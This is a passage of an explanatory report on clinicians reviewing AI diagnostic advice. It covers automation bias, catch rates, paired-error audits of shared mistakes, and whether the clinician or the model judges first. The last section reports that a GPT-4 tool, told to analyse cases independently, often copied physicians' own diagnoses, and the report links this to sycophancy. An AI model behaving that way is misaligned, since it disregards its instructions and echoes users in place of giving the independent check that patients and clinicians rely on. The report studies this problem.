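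The overall effect depends on how often each of these happens. Suppose, with invented numbers, that unaided clinicians diagnose 75% of patients correctly and that an AI is right about 90%. Clinicians who see correct advice are right 85% of the time, and those who see wrong advice are right 55% of the time. Together they reach

0.9 × 85% + 0.1 × 55% = 82%.

Clinicians who review the AI's advice are more accurate than clinicians alone but less accurate than the AI alone. Among 1,000 patients, good advice adds 90 correct diagnoses and bad advice removes 20, so average accuracy rises by 7 percentage points. The clinicians still do worse than the AI because they reject its correct advice and make a wrong diagnosis in 135 cases, but correct only 55 of its 100 errors.

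More generally, if correct advice raises accuracy by g points, wrong advice lowers it by l points, and a share e of the advice is wrong, then the AI helps on average as long as

e < g / (g + l).

If correct AI advice raises a clinician's accuracy by 10 percentage points and wrong advice lowers it by 20, the AI helps on average as long as less than a third of its advice is wrong. But this average treats all errors as equal. If the AI gives wrong advice for 100 of 1,000 patients, 20 patients are harmed and 90 benefit, and the 20 may lose more than the 90 gain.

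The pattern in this example is common in published trials. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) combined 106 experiments from many fields and found that people with AI generally did better than people alone, but on average worse than whichever of the two did better alone. In clinical medicine, *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (Amoei, Poenaru and Fraser, 2026) cites a meta-analysis by Wang and colleagues (2026) in which teams of clinicians and LLMs did not reliably beat the better of the two. *AI Consilium* (2026), a study of LLMs as a source of second opinions, cites the same meta-analysis among the evidence that clinicians with an LLM do better on average than clinicians alone on several diagnostic measures. It adds that the size of the benefit varies widely and that the risk of publication bias is substantial. Such bias would make the true benefit smaller than the reported average.

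In one trial, clinicians mostly failed to use good advice. Physicians in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) diagnosed vignettes with or without an LLM. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* reports that the 50 participants had a median score of 76% with the model and 74% without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians without it.

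A campaign to make reviewers more sceptical could therefore backfire. If they became equally suspicious of all advice, they would catch more errors but also reject more correct advice. A review step needs to help them tell correct advice from wrong advice.

### What changes the catch rate

**How visible the error is.** According to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, people are more likely to defer to an AI when its output is harder to verify. Ashoo divides verification of an AI answer into three checks: that its sources exist and contain the claims attributed to them, that the AI interpreted them correctly, and that its conclusion follows and suits the patient. A physician can do the first by following a citation, but the last may require her to repeat most of the work the AI was supposed to save her.

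Omissions are even harder to catch. *Black Box Warning*, a paper on LLMs in infectious disease consultation, predicts that automation bias will lead to errors of omission as well as errors of commission, in which a clinician acts on wrong advice. A radiologist can check a region that an AI has highlighted for signs of a bleed, but if the AI has highlighted nothing, she has no particular place to look.

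A reviewer is unlikely to notice that a treatment recommendation is wrong if she would not have known the right treatment herself. *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026) reports an experiment in which 228 physicians, most of them highly experienced, chose the optimal treatment in only 47.1% of decisions before seeing any AI advice. The researchers had picked these cases partly because their own model performed poorly on complex ones, so the physicians often missed the optimal treatment in the kind of case where the model most needed correction.

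There is little good evidence that explanations help a reviewer catch bad AI advice, even though they give her reasoning to check. *AI Consilium* describes a randomised vignette study by Jabbour and colleagues (2023), in which systematically biased AI recommendations made clinicians less accurate. Visual explanations, which should have shown the clinicians what the AI was relying on, did not eliminate the effect.

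Written explanations may be worse, because an LLM can argue as fluently for a wrong diagnosis as for a right one. In another study cited in *AI Consilium*, Umerenkov and colleagues (2023) found that LLM explanations made physicians more likely to agree with the diagnoses they were shown, even though the explanations themselves contained errors. *Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration* (Teng, Tan and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial with 111 novice medical students. Misleading explanations significantly reduced the students' accuracy, but correct explanations gave no significant improvement over none. The result may not apply to specialists, who know more facts that could contradict a bad argument.

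These findings weaken the case for the American exemption described earlier, because a clinician can review the basis for a wrong recommendation and still be persuaded.

LLMs write in the same confident tone whether they are right or wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?* says it is plausible that this tone makes automation bias more likely, but notes that none of the studies it identified tested this directly. A more useful signal would show the reviewer which outputs to doubt.

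Qazi, Ali and colleagues tested such a signal in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a June 2026 preprint. They gave 72 AI-trained physicians six vignettes with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1, and again planted significant errors in three of the recommendations. One group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, a numerical accuracy rating derived from three LLMs of different families and shown with a coloured traffic light. Physicians who saw these cues scored 7.6 percentage points higher than those who did not (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

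Unlike an explanation, the light can differ for good and bad recommendations, so it does not have to make physicians suspicious of both. But if the three other models make the same mistake as ChatGPT, the light will be green and the physician will have one more reason to accept a wrong answer. A hospital would need to know how often that happens with ChatGPT's natural errors before relying on the light.

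The first Qazi trial shows that 20 hours of training did not make physicians immune to bad advice. The trial could not show whether training reduced automation bias, because every participant had taken the course, so it does not support Ashoo's claim that the training made no difference. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* cites recent work suggesting that physicians gain more from an LLM when they also receive AI-literacy training. A course could help physicians get more from good advice while giving them little protection from bad advice, and it would look successful in an evaluation that measured only average accuracy.

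General lessons about LLMs probably help clinicians less than specific lessons about the tool they are using. A radiologist who knows that a haemorrhage detector tends to miss small bleeds near the skull knows where to look. If she knows only that AI can be wrong, she has to search every scan equally hard.

None of the trials by Qazi, Dratsch or Goh varied the time available, so they cannot show how quickly the catch rate falls when physicians have less time. In Goh's trial, where physicians had time to think, those with the LLM spent an average of 519 seconds on each case and those without it spent 565, a difference that was not statistically significant. In a later trial by Goh's group on patient-care decisions, also described in *AI Consilium*, physicians with GPT-4 scored higher but took longer. A hospital that shortens appointments because it has bought an LLM may be asking its doctors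 to review faster than the participants in these trials did.

### Whether the trials resemble practice

A reasonable objection to this evidence is that the AI advice was wrong more often than it would be in practice. In the first Qazi trial, half of the recommendations offered to one group contained a planted error, and in Dratsch's study, 30% of the suggestions after the first ten mammograms were wrong. A hospital would not knowingly keep a tool that failed so often, and a doctor would soon stop following its advice.

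The objection is right about the 14-point figure, which is not a forecast of what will happen in a hospital. Three of the six cases had errors, so an average loss of 14 points across all six means a loss of about 28 points for each case with an error. If only 5% of a real model's outputs were wrong and each did the same damage, average accuracy would fall by 1.4 points.

The catch rate measures how often clinicians notice an error once it has occurred. It is probably higher in trials than in practice because errors are more frequent in trials. A physician who notices one bad recommendation among six has good reason to check the next, while a radiologist who has seen 200 correct outputs in a row has learned to expect the next one to be correct.

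Other features of the trials have the same effect. Participants knew that researchers would mark their answers. Qazi's physicians had an average of 12.5 minutes for each patient, compared with eight minutes for the radiologist in the previous section, and they didn't have to run a ward at the same time.

But some features of a vignette make errors harder to catch. The physician cannot examine the patient, ask a colleague or wait for tomorrow's blood test, any of which might expose a wrong diagnosis before it did much harm. She has not had several months to learn how the tool tends to behave. No patient will suffer if she is wrong, so she may not try as hard as she would at work. Planted errors can also be harder or easier to catch than natural ones. A researcher may write a more plausible mistake than the model would make, while the model's natural mistakes may cluster in cases that the physician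 is also likely to find difficult.

Evidence from ordinary care is scarce, but it suggests that reviewers can do better than Dratsch's radiologists when an error is easy to see. *Black Box Warning* cites a study of electrocardiograms (recordings of the heart's electrical activity) that a computer had wrongly interpreted as atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm. Clinicians accepted the wrong interpretation in a quarter of cases and presumably corrected or disregarded it in the rest. These errors were relatively easy to catch because clinicians could check the tracing and atrial fibrillation is a common diagnosis. Even so, 10% of cases led to unnecessary treatment with drugs to control the rhythm or prevent clots.

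*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a more recent trial, looked for signs that physicians were copying an LLM by comparing the notes of physicians who had the chatbot's help with those of physicians who did not. A classifier could barely tell the two sets of notes apart, and diagnoses, test ordering and treatment plans did not differ significantly. The researchers took this as compelling evidence that physicians were not adopting the chatbot's output directly.

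It is reassuring about wholesale copying, but it is weak evidence about the catch rate. If the chatbot was usually right, physicians who copied its diagnoses could have written notes similar to those of physicians who reached the same diagnoses themselves. To tell them apart, the researchers would have needed to find the cases where the chatbot was wrong and see what the physicians did next.

Realistic simulations fall between written vignettes and clinical practice. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* again reported a sign of overreliance, this time among physicians who received AI suggestions while talking to a simulated patient. Overreliance is therefore not confined to written cases. The timing may have contributed, because the suggestions arrived before the physicians had finished forming their own view.

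Trials can understate or overstate how many AI errors clinicians catch in practice, depending on the task. Clinicians may catch more than the trials suggest when the evidence is on the screen and they know the tool's usual faults, as with an ECG. They will probably catch fewer when errors are rare, the queue is long and an output takes ten minutes to verify. A department working under those harder conditions should not plan on a lone reviewer stopping even half of the serious errors until it has measured her catch rate on its own cases.

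## Measuring whether clinician and model make the same mistakes

A clinician can correct a model only on cases that she gets right and it gets wrong. If both miss the same bleed, comparing their answers will not reveal the error. The same limit applies if the hospital uses AI to check the clinician.

A model's accuracy does not show how often it makes the same mistakes as clinicians. Suppose that clinicians get 95 of 1,000 cases wrong, and that a hospital can choose between two models that each get 75 wrong, an accuracy of 92.5%. The first model's 75 errors are all on cases that clinicians also get wrong, so it could correct at most 20 of their 95 errors. The second model is wrong only on cases that clinicians get right, so it could correct all 95.

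Amoei and colleagues therefore want each hospital to measure the overlap on its own cases before it adopts an LLM, using a method they call a paired-error audit. The audit only requires marking each answer right or wrong, so it would also work for a tool such as the haemorrhage detector.

### How the audit works

Clinicians first record a diagnosis and plan for each case without seeing the model's output. The evaluators then run the model on the same information, using a fixed version that nobody changes during the audit. The model must not see the clinicians' answers either, because it may repeat them. Finally, the evaluators score both sets of answers against a reference standard chosen in advance, and sort the cases into four cells. In the example that Amoei and colleagues give, an audit of 1,000 cases produces these counts:

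| | Model right | Model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Clinician right** | 845 | 60 (model-only errors) |
| **Clinician wrong** | 80 (clinician-only errors) | 15 (shared errors) |

Using the model could protect the patient in the 80 cases where only the clinician was wrong, but it could mislead the clinician in the 60 cases where only the model was wrong.

These counts show what could happen. To see what clinicians actually do with the model's advice, the hospital repeats the audit while they are using the model. Before starting, it also sets thresholds for two decisions. The first is whether the model is accurate enough and shares few enough errors with clinicians. The second is whether the harm from model-only errors is manageable and clinicians still exercise their own judgement.

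Mistakes in the reference standard can look like shared errors. Suppose the experts who set the standard are wrong about 5 of the 1,000 cases in a yes/no task. The clinician and the model will usually both be right about those cases, so the evaluators will mark both wrong. That could create about four false shared errors, more than a quarter of the 15 in the example. Someone should re-examine every shared error before the hospital draws any conclusion from the total.

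### How much overlap to expect by chance

In the example, the clinician is wrong in 9.5% of cases and the model in 7.5%, so chance alone would produce shared errors in

0.095 × 0.075 = 0.71% of cases.

The audit found 1.5%, or 2.1 times as many. Kuncheva and Whitaker (2003), in *Measures of Diversity in Classifier Ensembles*, give a formula for the correlation between two sets of right and wrong answers:

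r = (a × d − b × c) / √((a + b)(c + d)(a + c)(b + d))

Here a is the number of cases both get right, d the number both get wrong, b the number of model-only errors and c the number of clinician-only errors. The example gives

r = (845 × 15 − 60 × 80) / √(905 × 95 × 925 × 75) = 0.10.

When errors are rare, a correlation of 0.10 is enough to double the number that both reviewers make. Kuncheva and Whitaker compared ten measures of this kind and doubted how useful they were for building accurate teams in practice. A hospital should therefore look at the four counts rather than simply choose the model with the lowest correlation.

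Hard cases alone can produce as much overlap as the audit found. Suppose 100 of the 1,000 cases are hard, and the clinician gets 50 of these wrong and the model 25. Among the other 900, the clinician gets 45 wrong and the model 50. If their errors are unrelated within each group, they will both be wrong on an average of 12.5 hard cases and 2.5 easy ones, for a total of 15 shared errors, as in the audit.

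For this reason, Amoei and colleagues recommend reporting the counts separately for each kind of case, and using the model only where the overlap is low. In this illustration, the hospital could rely on the clinician and the model as independent checks for the 900 easy cases. It would need another arrangement for the hard cases, and a way to recognise them in advance.

### Why 1,000 cases may not be enough

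Amoei and colleagues suggest rejecting a model if shared errors exceed, for example, 1.2 times the number expected by chance. In their example the limit is 0.86% of cases. The measured rate is 1.5%, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.9% to 2.5%. The model fails because the whole interval is above the limit.

Passing would be hard even for a good model. If the confidence interval includes the limit, the result is inconclusive, and the hospital must assess more cases or restrict the model's use. A clear pass in a 1,000-case audit requires two or fewer shared errors, but a clinician and model with unrelated errors would average about seven. Amoei and colleagues calculate that such a pair would pass only 3% of audits with 1,000 cases and 60% of audits with 20,000. If experts needed five minutes to establish the right answer for each case, 20,000 cases would take almost 1,700 hours, or about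 a year of one person's work.

Few hospitals have the resources to run an audit that large for one tool. Several hospitals with similar patients could pool their cases, though this would hide differences between their clinicians. A single hospital can use a smaller audit to look for a very large overlap between clinician and model mistakes and to find the kinds of case where it occurs.

Dangerous errors need a stricter limit, which is even harder to test. Amoei and colleagues note that if serious harm occurs in about 1% of cases, an audit of 1,000 will include only about ten such cases. They consider this the minimum for detecting such harm, but too few for a precise estimate. An audit of a haemorrhage detector also needs separate counts for missed bleeds and false alarms.

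### What happens when they disagree

The illustration below applies invented behaviour to the audit's counts. It assumes a yes/no task, such as deciding whether a scan shows a bleed, so the clinician and the model disagree whenever exactly one of them is wrong. It also assumes that the clinician forms her own view first and never changes it when the model agrees with her.

If the clinician never changes her mind, she stops all 60 model-only errors, and only the 15 shared errors escape, or 1.5% of cases. If she instead gives up her correct judgement for the model's wrong one in half of those 60 cases, another 30 errors escape, bringing the total to 45, or 4.5% of cases. The number of escaped model errors triples even though the model is no less accurate.

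She may also benefit from the model's advice. If she accepts half of its corrections, she removes 40 of her own 80 clinician-only errors and keeps the other 40. The final number of errors is

15 + 30 + 40 = 85, or 8.5% of cases.

This error rate is lower than the clinician's alone (9.5%) but higher than the model's alone (7.5%). She would do just as well by choosing at random between her answer and the model's whenever they disagreed. If she still adopted half of the errors that only the model makes, she would have to accept more than 62.5% of its corrections to do better than the model alone.

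The choice of measure can hide this problem. *Human-AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent* (2026) reports a "misleading rate", the fraction of initially correct diagnoses that physicians wrongly overturned after seeing AI advice. In the illustration, this rate is 30 out of 905, or 3.3%, which seems harmless. But most of those 905 diagnoses were never at risk, because the model was right about them too. A hospital should also report how many of the model-only errors the clinician adopted, which in the illustration is 30 out of 60, or half.

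Amoei and colleagues recommend sending disagreements to an independent second clinician, who is the third reader if the model counts as a reader. In this example the hospital would refer 140 of every 1,000 cases. The 15 shared errors would remain because the first clinician and the model agreed on them. If the third reader is wrong on 10% of the referred cases, she adds 14 errors and the total falls to 2.9% of cases. If she is wrong on 30%, she adds 42 and the total is 5.7%, which is still lower than the error rate of either the clinician or the model alone.

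The 10% figure is probably optimistic. The first clinician was wrong on 80 of the 140 disputed cases, or 57%, and a third reader with similar training may struggle with many of the same ones. If the third reader is wrong on 43% of them, the arrangement does no better than the model alone.

Some evidence suggests that human readers share errors in this way. In *Tool and Trainer?* (2025), an experiment on cancer diagnosis, participants without AI were right 67.8% of the time on average. Combining their answers by majority vote raised accuracy to 70.5%, but would have raised it to 75.6% if their errors had been independent. Participants who had AI help during the task made more varied errors and gained more from combining their answers. Showing AI output to several readers therefore does not always make their errors more alike.

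The overlap matters much more if someone can settle disagreements well. The next table keeps the clinician's error rate at 9.5% and the model's at 7.5%, and changes only the number of errors they share:

| Shared errors per 1,000 cases | Disagreements | Total error if a coin settles them | Total error if a third reader is wrong on 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 170 | 8.5% | 1.7% |
| 15 | 140 | 8.5% | 2.9% |
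| 75 | 20 | 8.5% | 7.7% |

If a coin toss settles disagreements between the clinician and the model, a hospital gains nothing from choosing a model that makes different mistakes, since each extra chance to correct the clinician comes with an extra chance to mislead her. If a good third reader settles them, choosing such a model can reduce the total error from 7.7% to 1.7%. It also leads to more referrals, and a hospital without enough staff to handle them will get little of the benefit.

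### How much errors overlap in practice

Engineers learned not to assume independent errors long before hospitals used LLMs. Some safety-critical systems run several versions of a program, written by separate teams, and compare their outputs or take a majority vote. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) describes a test of whether such versions fail independently. Students at two American universities wrote 27 versions of a program to decide whether radar signals called for launching an interceptor missile. The researchers then ran every version on a million test cases.

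The programs were very reliable, and 23 of them were right on more than 99.9% of the tests. Yet two or more programs failed together on 1,255 tests. If they had failed independently at their individual rates, this would have happened on only about 126 tests. On two tests, eight programs failed together.

Some of the students made the same mistakes without discussing the work. Four assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles would give the same result as comparing the angles, which was untrue at the precision they were using. More than one overlooked one of the ways in which three points can lie on a straight line. Students at different universities also had failures in common, so they had not simply learned the mistakes from the same teachers. Knight and Leveson cautioned that the result might not extend to other programs, and it doesn't measure the overlap between a doctor's errors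 and an LLM's. It does show that working separately is not enough to make errors independent.

*Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes* (Zöller, Berger and colleagues, 2025) directly compares doctors and LLMs on 2,133 written cases from an online platform. The dataset included 40,762 sets of diagnoses from physicians. Five LLMs, including GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, each listed their five most likely diagnoses for the same cases.

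The models left out the correct diagnosis in 34% to 54% of cases. Individual physicians included it in 30% to 38% of the cases that a given model had missed, so they could often have corrected the model. But they missed the other 62% to 70%, compared with 49% of cases overall. Shared errors were therefore about 1.3 to 1.4 times as common as they would be if the errors were independent. The correlation is about 0.3. It is higher than in the audit example, even though the ratio is lower, because errors were much more frequent, which is another reason to report the counts.

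Combining a physician's answers with a model's still gave better results than either alone, partly because diagnosis has many possible wrong answers. When a physician and a model were both wrong, they agreed on the top diagnosis less often than they did across all cases. Disagreement can therefore reveal some shared errors that would stay hidden in a yes/no task, although a third reader would have to find an answer that neither had put first.

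Two LLMs agreed with each other more often than an LLM agreed with a physician, especially when both were wrong. This adds to the doubts about the previous section's traffic light, whose ratings came from other LLMs. The models that Zöller and colleagues tested are now old, and the platform may have chosen cases for their educational value. They think the improvement they found is probably an upper limit on what to expect in practice.

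A much smaller study suggests that the overlap persists in newer models. *Performance of Clinical AI System and Physicians and Frontier Language Models* (Nkansah, Plotnitskaya and colleagues, 2026) compared eight physicians with five AI systems, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6, on 150 synthetic primary-care consultations in Polish. All five systems chose the wrong main diagnosis in eight cases. Every physician who answered also chose the wrong diagnosis in seven of these cases, although physicians were right 57% of the time overall. Only one or two physicians answered each case, and several of the researchers work for the company that makes one of the systems. When everyone gets a case wrong, the reference answer may itself be questionable, particularly if the case is synthetic.

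In breast screening, the overlap is real but partial. Jiang, Gandomkar and colleagues (2024), in *AI for interpreting screening mammograms*, studied 729 Australian women whose cancers were found at screening after two radiologists had passed an earlier mammogram as normal. A panel of radiologists looked back and judged that about a quarter of the cancers had been visible on the earlier images and should have led to action. The researchers tested two AI models on these missed cancers and on the rest:

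| | Missed cancers detected | Other cancers detected |
|---|---|---|
| GMIC model | 83.0% | 89.5% |
| GLAM model | 79.8% | 87.3% |

Both models were about 1.6 times as likely to miss a cancer if two radiologists had missed it. They also did worse on tumours whose position radiologists disagreed about. They still detected about four in five of the cancers the radiologists had missed, which suggests that AI could catch some cancers that double reading misses. It is not entirely clear from the paper whether the models read the earlier images or the later ones. If they read the later ones, the tumours had had time to grow, so the figures overstate what AI would have caught when the radiologists missed them.

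These results suggest that a limit of 1.2 times chance is too strict to use alone. All five models that Zöller and colleagues tested would have exceeded it, yet each generally improved on a physician's answers. A better test for a hospital is whether its intended workflow reduces total error, and especially serious error. The hospital can use the four counts to estimate this in advance for several workflows.

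Hospitals have no published results from their peers to compare with their own. Amoei and colleagues know of no published audit that uses a deploying hospital's cases to sort the errors of unaided clinicians and a fixed LLM into these four cells.

### When the model changes

An audit applies only to the version of the model that the hospital tested. An update can make a model more accurate but a worse check on clinicians, if a larger share of its remaining errors are ones clinicians also make. Suppose a new version cuts model-only errors from 60 to 20 per 1,000 cases, while shared errors rise from 15 to 25. The model's error rate falls from 7.5% to 4.5%. But if a third reader settles disagreements and is wrong on 10% of them, the hospital's total error rate rises from 2.9% to 3.4%.

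Amoei and colleagues call this "complementarity drift". It can also happen without an update, as clinicians learn to defer to the model. To detect it, they recommend repeating the four counts on samples from ordinary practice. They also recommend giving named people the power to pause the tool and doing a new audit after any material version change. They acknowledge that this will be hardest where vendors update their models often. A hospital that expects frequent updates should ask for a contract that guarantees advance notice and the right to keep using the audited version while it tests the next one.

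## Deciding whether the clinician or the AI judges first

Whether a clinician forms a judgement of her own may depend on when the software shows her the model's output. A hospital can often decide this itself, through a software setting or a step in the procedure. It has three main options:

| Arrangement | What happens | What it protects | What it costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI first | The clinician sees the output, then decides | Speed, and early access to good advice | The clinician's independent judgement |
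| Clinician first | The clinician records a judgement, sees the output, then keeps or changes her answer | Her judgement, at least until she sees the output | An extra step in every case |
| Parallel | The clinician and the model work separately, and someone compares their answers later | Both judgements | A delay before anyone notices a disagreement |

Having the AI judge first suits urgent alerts. A haemorrhage detector can move a scan to the top of the queue only if it analyses the scan before the radiologist reads it.

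Having the clinician judge first is the best-known form of cognitive forcing, which means adding a step that makes the clinician think the case through. The AI's output is then meant to update her judgement instead of anchoring it. Judging first also gives the hospital a steady supply of readings made without the AI.

A parallel arrangement can take less time because nobody has to recheck cases where the two answers agree. Suppose a radiologist reads 60 scans in a shift. If she spends a minute comparing her answer with the AI's on every scan, she needs an extra hour. If software compares the answers and flags disagreements on 14% of scans, she needs about 17 minutes to review them at two minutes each. But by the time she reviews a disagreement, she may have moved on to other patients, and the treating team may have acted on her first report.

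*Real-Life Performance of a Commercially Available AI Tool for Post-Traumatic Intracranial Hemorrhage* (2025) describes a radiology service that used two of these arrangements. During the day, residents and senior radiologists saw the AI's results immediately. At night, residents wrote preliminary reports without the AI, and a senior radiologist added its results the next morning. The night arrangement kept the residents' judgement independent, but a bleed they missed could go unflagged for hours. Comparing the two shifts would not isolate the effect of when clinicians see the AI's results, because tiredness and staffing also differ between day and night.

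### Early experiments on reading order

Cognitive forcing comes from medicine, where it includes checklists and diagnostic time-outs. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) applied it to people using AI in *To Trust or to Think*. They showed 199 members of the public photographs of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrate with something similar in flavour. A simulated AI suggested replacements and explained them, but it picked the wrong ingredient in a quarter of the meals.

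Some participants saw the suggestion immediately. Others had to answer first, wait 30 seconds or click a button to request it. The table shows how often participants picked the right ingredient to replace:

| | No AI | Suggestion shown at once | Cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| All meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Meals where the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |

Cognitive forcing more than tripled the share of correct answers when the AI was wrong, but participants who received it still did much worse than people with no AI. It made almost no difference to accuracy across all meals. The averages imply that forcing reduced accuracy from about 72% to about 67% on the meals where the AI was right, so participants also followed less of the AI's correct advice.

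The three forcing steps did not differ significantly, so the experiment does not show that answering first works better than a short delay. Participants who reported more trust in the AI also tended to do worse when it was wrong. A hospital that chose a design by asking staff which they preferred could easily pick the less safe one.

A year later, *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022) compared the two orders among experts. Nineteen veterinary radiologists at the pet healthcare company Mars checked X-rays of 40 dogs, each for 33 possible findings. Eleven radiologists saw the AI's results alongside the image, and eight recorded their own findings before seeing the AI's. The AI gave a confidence score for every finding and displayed a red flag if the score was 60% or higher.

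Radiologists who saw the AI first reported 71% of the flagged findings, compared with 65% in the clinician-first group. The clearest evidence that the flags influenced them comes from findings close to the 60% threshold, where the AI's confidence was nearly the same but only some findings had a flag:

| AI confidence | AI first: finding reported | Clinician first: finding reported |
|---|---|---|
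| 55% to 59% (no flag) | 20% | 25% |
| 60% to 65% (flag) | 48% | 40% |

The share of findings that radiologists reported rose by 28 percentage points across the threshold in the AI-first group and 15 points in the clinician-first group. The flags had much less influence on findings that needed immediate care. Radiologists reported 67% of these findings in the AI-first group and 65% in the clinician-first group, perhaps because both groups examined them more carefully.

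Overall accuracy was 91% with AI first and 90% with clinician first. This comparison is not very informative, because only about 7% of the possible findings were present, so a radiologist who reported nothing would have been about 93% accurate. About half of the AI's flags were false alarms, and the AI-first group was more likely to accept flags, whether right or wrong.

After seeing the AI's results, clinicians in the clinician-first group changed only 70 of their 10,560 answers, or roughly 5% of those on which they had disagreed with the AI. The AI was more accurate than they were on most measures, so they probably missed many useful corrections.

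Radiologists who judged before seeing the AI's result were also less inclined to ask for help. When they saw a critical finding that the AI had not flagged, they wanted a colleague's opinion 9% of the time, compared with 22% when the AI went first. A hospital that relies on disagreements to trigger a second reading may therefore need to refer those cases automatically.

Recording an answer first did not take noticeably longer. Both groups averaged about 190 seconds per image, though with only 19 participants, the experiment could have missed a real difference. The clinician-first group was still less convinced that the AI had sped them up, rating it 2.5 out of 7 for this, compared with 4.2 in the other group.

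### What happened when the AI began to fail

Schlicker and colleagues tested whether recording a judgement first would protect clinicians from an AI that was getting worse. The 48 participants were final-year medical students (37.5%), residents (39.6%) and experienced physicians (22.9%). Each listened to 40 recorded heart sounds, in four blocks of ten, and classified them as normal or abnormal. The AI's accuracy fell from 90% in the first block to 60%, 50% and finally 0%.

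Half of the participants saw the AI's recommendation before each recording. The others listened, gave an answer and rated their confidence, then saw the recommendation and could change their answer. Everyone could replay the recordings as often as they liked.

Accuracy with the AI's help fell from 81.5% in the first block to 58.3% in the last, where every AI recommendation was wrong. Recording a judgement first did not help overall. In the last block, the AI-first group was right 64.6% of the time and the clinician-first group 52.1%. Because there were only two possible answers, every error in that block was an agreement with the AI, so the clinician-first group agreed with it in about 48% of cases and the AI-first group in about 35%.

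The answers that the clinician-first group gave before seeing the AI stayed about as accurate throughout, so the recordings had not become harder. But the group's final answers became less accurate than these unaided ones, because clinicians who had interpreted the heart sounds correctly changed their answers after seeing the AI's.

Schlicker and colleagues suggest that participants doubted themselves before they doubted the AI. In the clinician-first group, confidence in the unaided answers had dropped significantly by the third block, but trust in the AI had not done so until the fourth. The researchers had told everyone that the AI was 96% accurate, so participants may have taken a disagreement with it as their own mistake. This would also help explain why only one in eight mentioned the AI's decline without prompting.

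This explanation is plausible but tentative, as Schlicker and colleagues acknowledge. On the study's five-point scales, participants' average confidence after seeing the AI fell by 0.35 between the first and last blocks, and their trust in it fell by 0.37. Because the total declines were almost equal, the argument depends on whether confidence or trust fell earlier.

The last block is also hard to interpret. To simulate a severe malfunction, the researchers paired the sound of one heart recording with the visual trace of another. The experiment cannot separate the effect of this mismatch from the effect of an AI that was always wrong. The 12.5-point gap between the groups is also imprecise. The published averages and standard deviations imply a 95% confidence interval from about −2 to 27 points, although the groups' accuracy did change in significantly different ways over the four blocks.

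The experiment is better evidence that having the clinician judge first can fail to help than that it does harm. Nearly half of the participants had no professional experience, and none could examine a patient or look at other results. A real model would also rarely drop from 90% accuracy to zero within 40 cases.

The clinician-first arrangement did have one benefit that accuracy scores do not capture. One group recorded its answers before seeing the AI, and without those answers the researchers could not have known that unaided performance had held steady. If clinicians' accuracy fell at a hospital with an AI-first workflow, the hospital could not tell whether the cases had become harder or the AI was misleading them.

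### What happened with a capable language model

A trial with an LLM gave more encouraging results for both orders. In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026) gave 70 American physicians up to six written cases to diagnose in an hour. The physicians used a version of GPT-4 instructed to act as a diagnostic partner. It listed its own diagnoses and next steps, compared them with the physician's and criticised both.

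The final analysis covered 254 completed cases:

| | Participants | Cases | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI first | 27 | 108 | 85% |
| Clinician first, final answer | 43 | 146 | 82% |
| Clinician first, answer before AI | The same 43 | The same 146 | 75% |

The last row is the trial's only measure of physicians working without AI, though they could use conventional resources such as Google and the medical database PubMed. It shows the clinician-first group's initial answers, so the rise from 75% to 82% includes any benefit from looking at a case twice. Physicians who knew they would soon see the AI's opinion may also have put less effort into their first answer. This probably did not lower the 75% figure much, because physicians using conventional resources had a median score of 74% in the earlier trial by Goh and colleagues, which used the same cases.

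The AI-first group scored 3 percentage points higher than the clinician-first group (95% confidence interval −1.7 to 7.6). The researchers designed the trial to detect a 10-point difference, so it cannot show that the two orders are equally good. On the final diagnosis and next steps, which matter most to a patient, the AI-first group scored 8.9 points higher, a statistically significant difference.

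In the clinician-first group, scores for those two parts rose in 52 cases after the physician saw the AI's opinion and fell in 12. A comparison of averages would not show those 12 declines. Seeing the AI's opinion first may also have lowered some scores, but the trial could not detect this because physicians in the AI-first group recorded no answers beforehand.

Cases took an average of 688 seconds when the clinician judged first and 631 seconds when the AI did, a difference that could be due to chance. Six participants in the clinician-first group did not always follow the procedure. Without them, the group's average rose to 723 seconds and the gap to 92 seconds, which was statistically significant. With that gap, a doctor who saw 20 such patients in a day would need about half an hour more.

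The way the AI presented its advice may have mattered more than whether it or the physician judged first. Goh and colleagues found that an ordinary chatbot barely improved physicians' scores on these cases, while physicians in both of Everett's groups improved substantially. Everett and colleagues attribute the difference to the design of their tool, since the underlying model scored about as well on its own in both trials. But their participants were also more familiar with generative AI. Only 8% had never used it, compared with 32% in the earlier trial.

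### When the clinician anchors the model

Having the clinician judge first protects her from the model's influence, but the model can then be swayed by her answer. In Everett's trial, physicians in the clinician-first group pasted the case and their own answers into the chat together. The researchers had instructed the model to analyse the case independently before considering the physician's answers.

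It often did not do so. The researchers took a sample of 29 cases from each group and checked whether all three of a physician's initial diagnoses appeared in the model's supposedly independent list. The physicians' answers in both comparisons came from the clinician-first group:

| | Model had not seen the physician's answers | Model had seen them |
|---|---|---|
| All of the physician's diagnoses appeared | 3% | 48% |
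| All of the physician's next steps appeared | 24% | 52% |

The model reproduced a complete set of diagnoses once in 29 cases when it had not seen them, and 14 times when it had. Everett and colleagues connect this anchoring with sycophancy, the tendency of LLMs to agree with their users, which can arise when developers train a model to produce answers that people rate highly.

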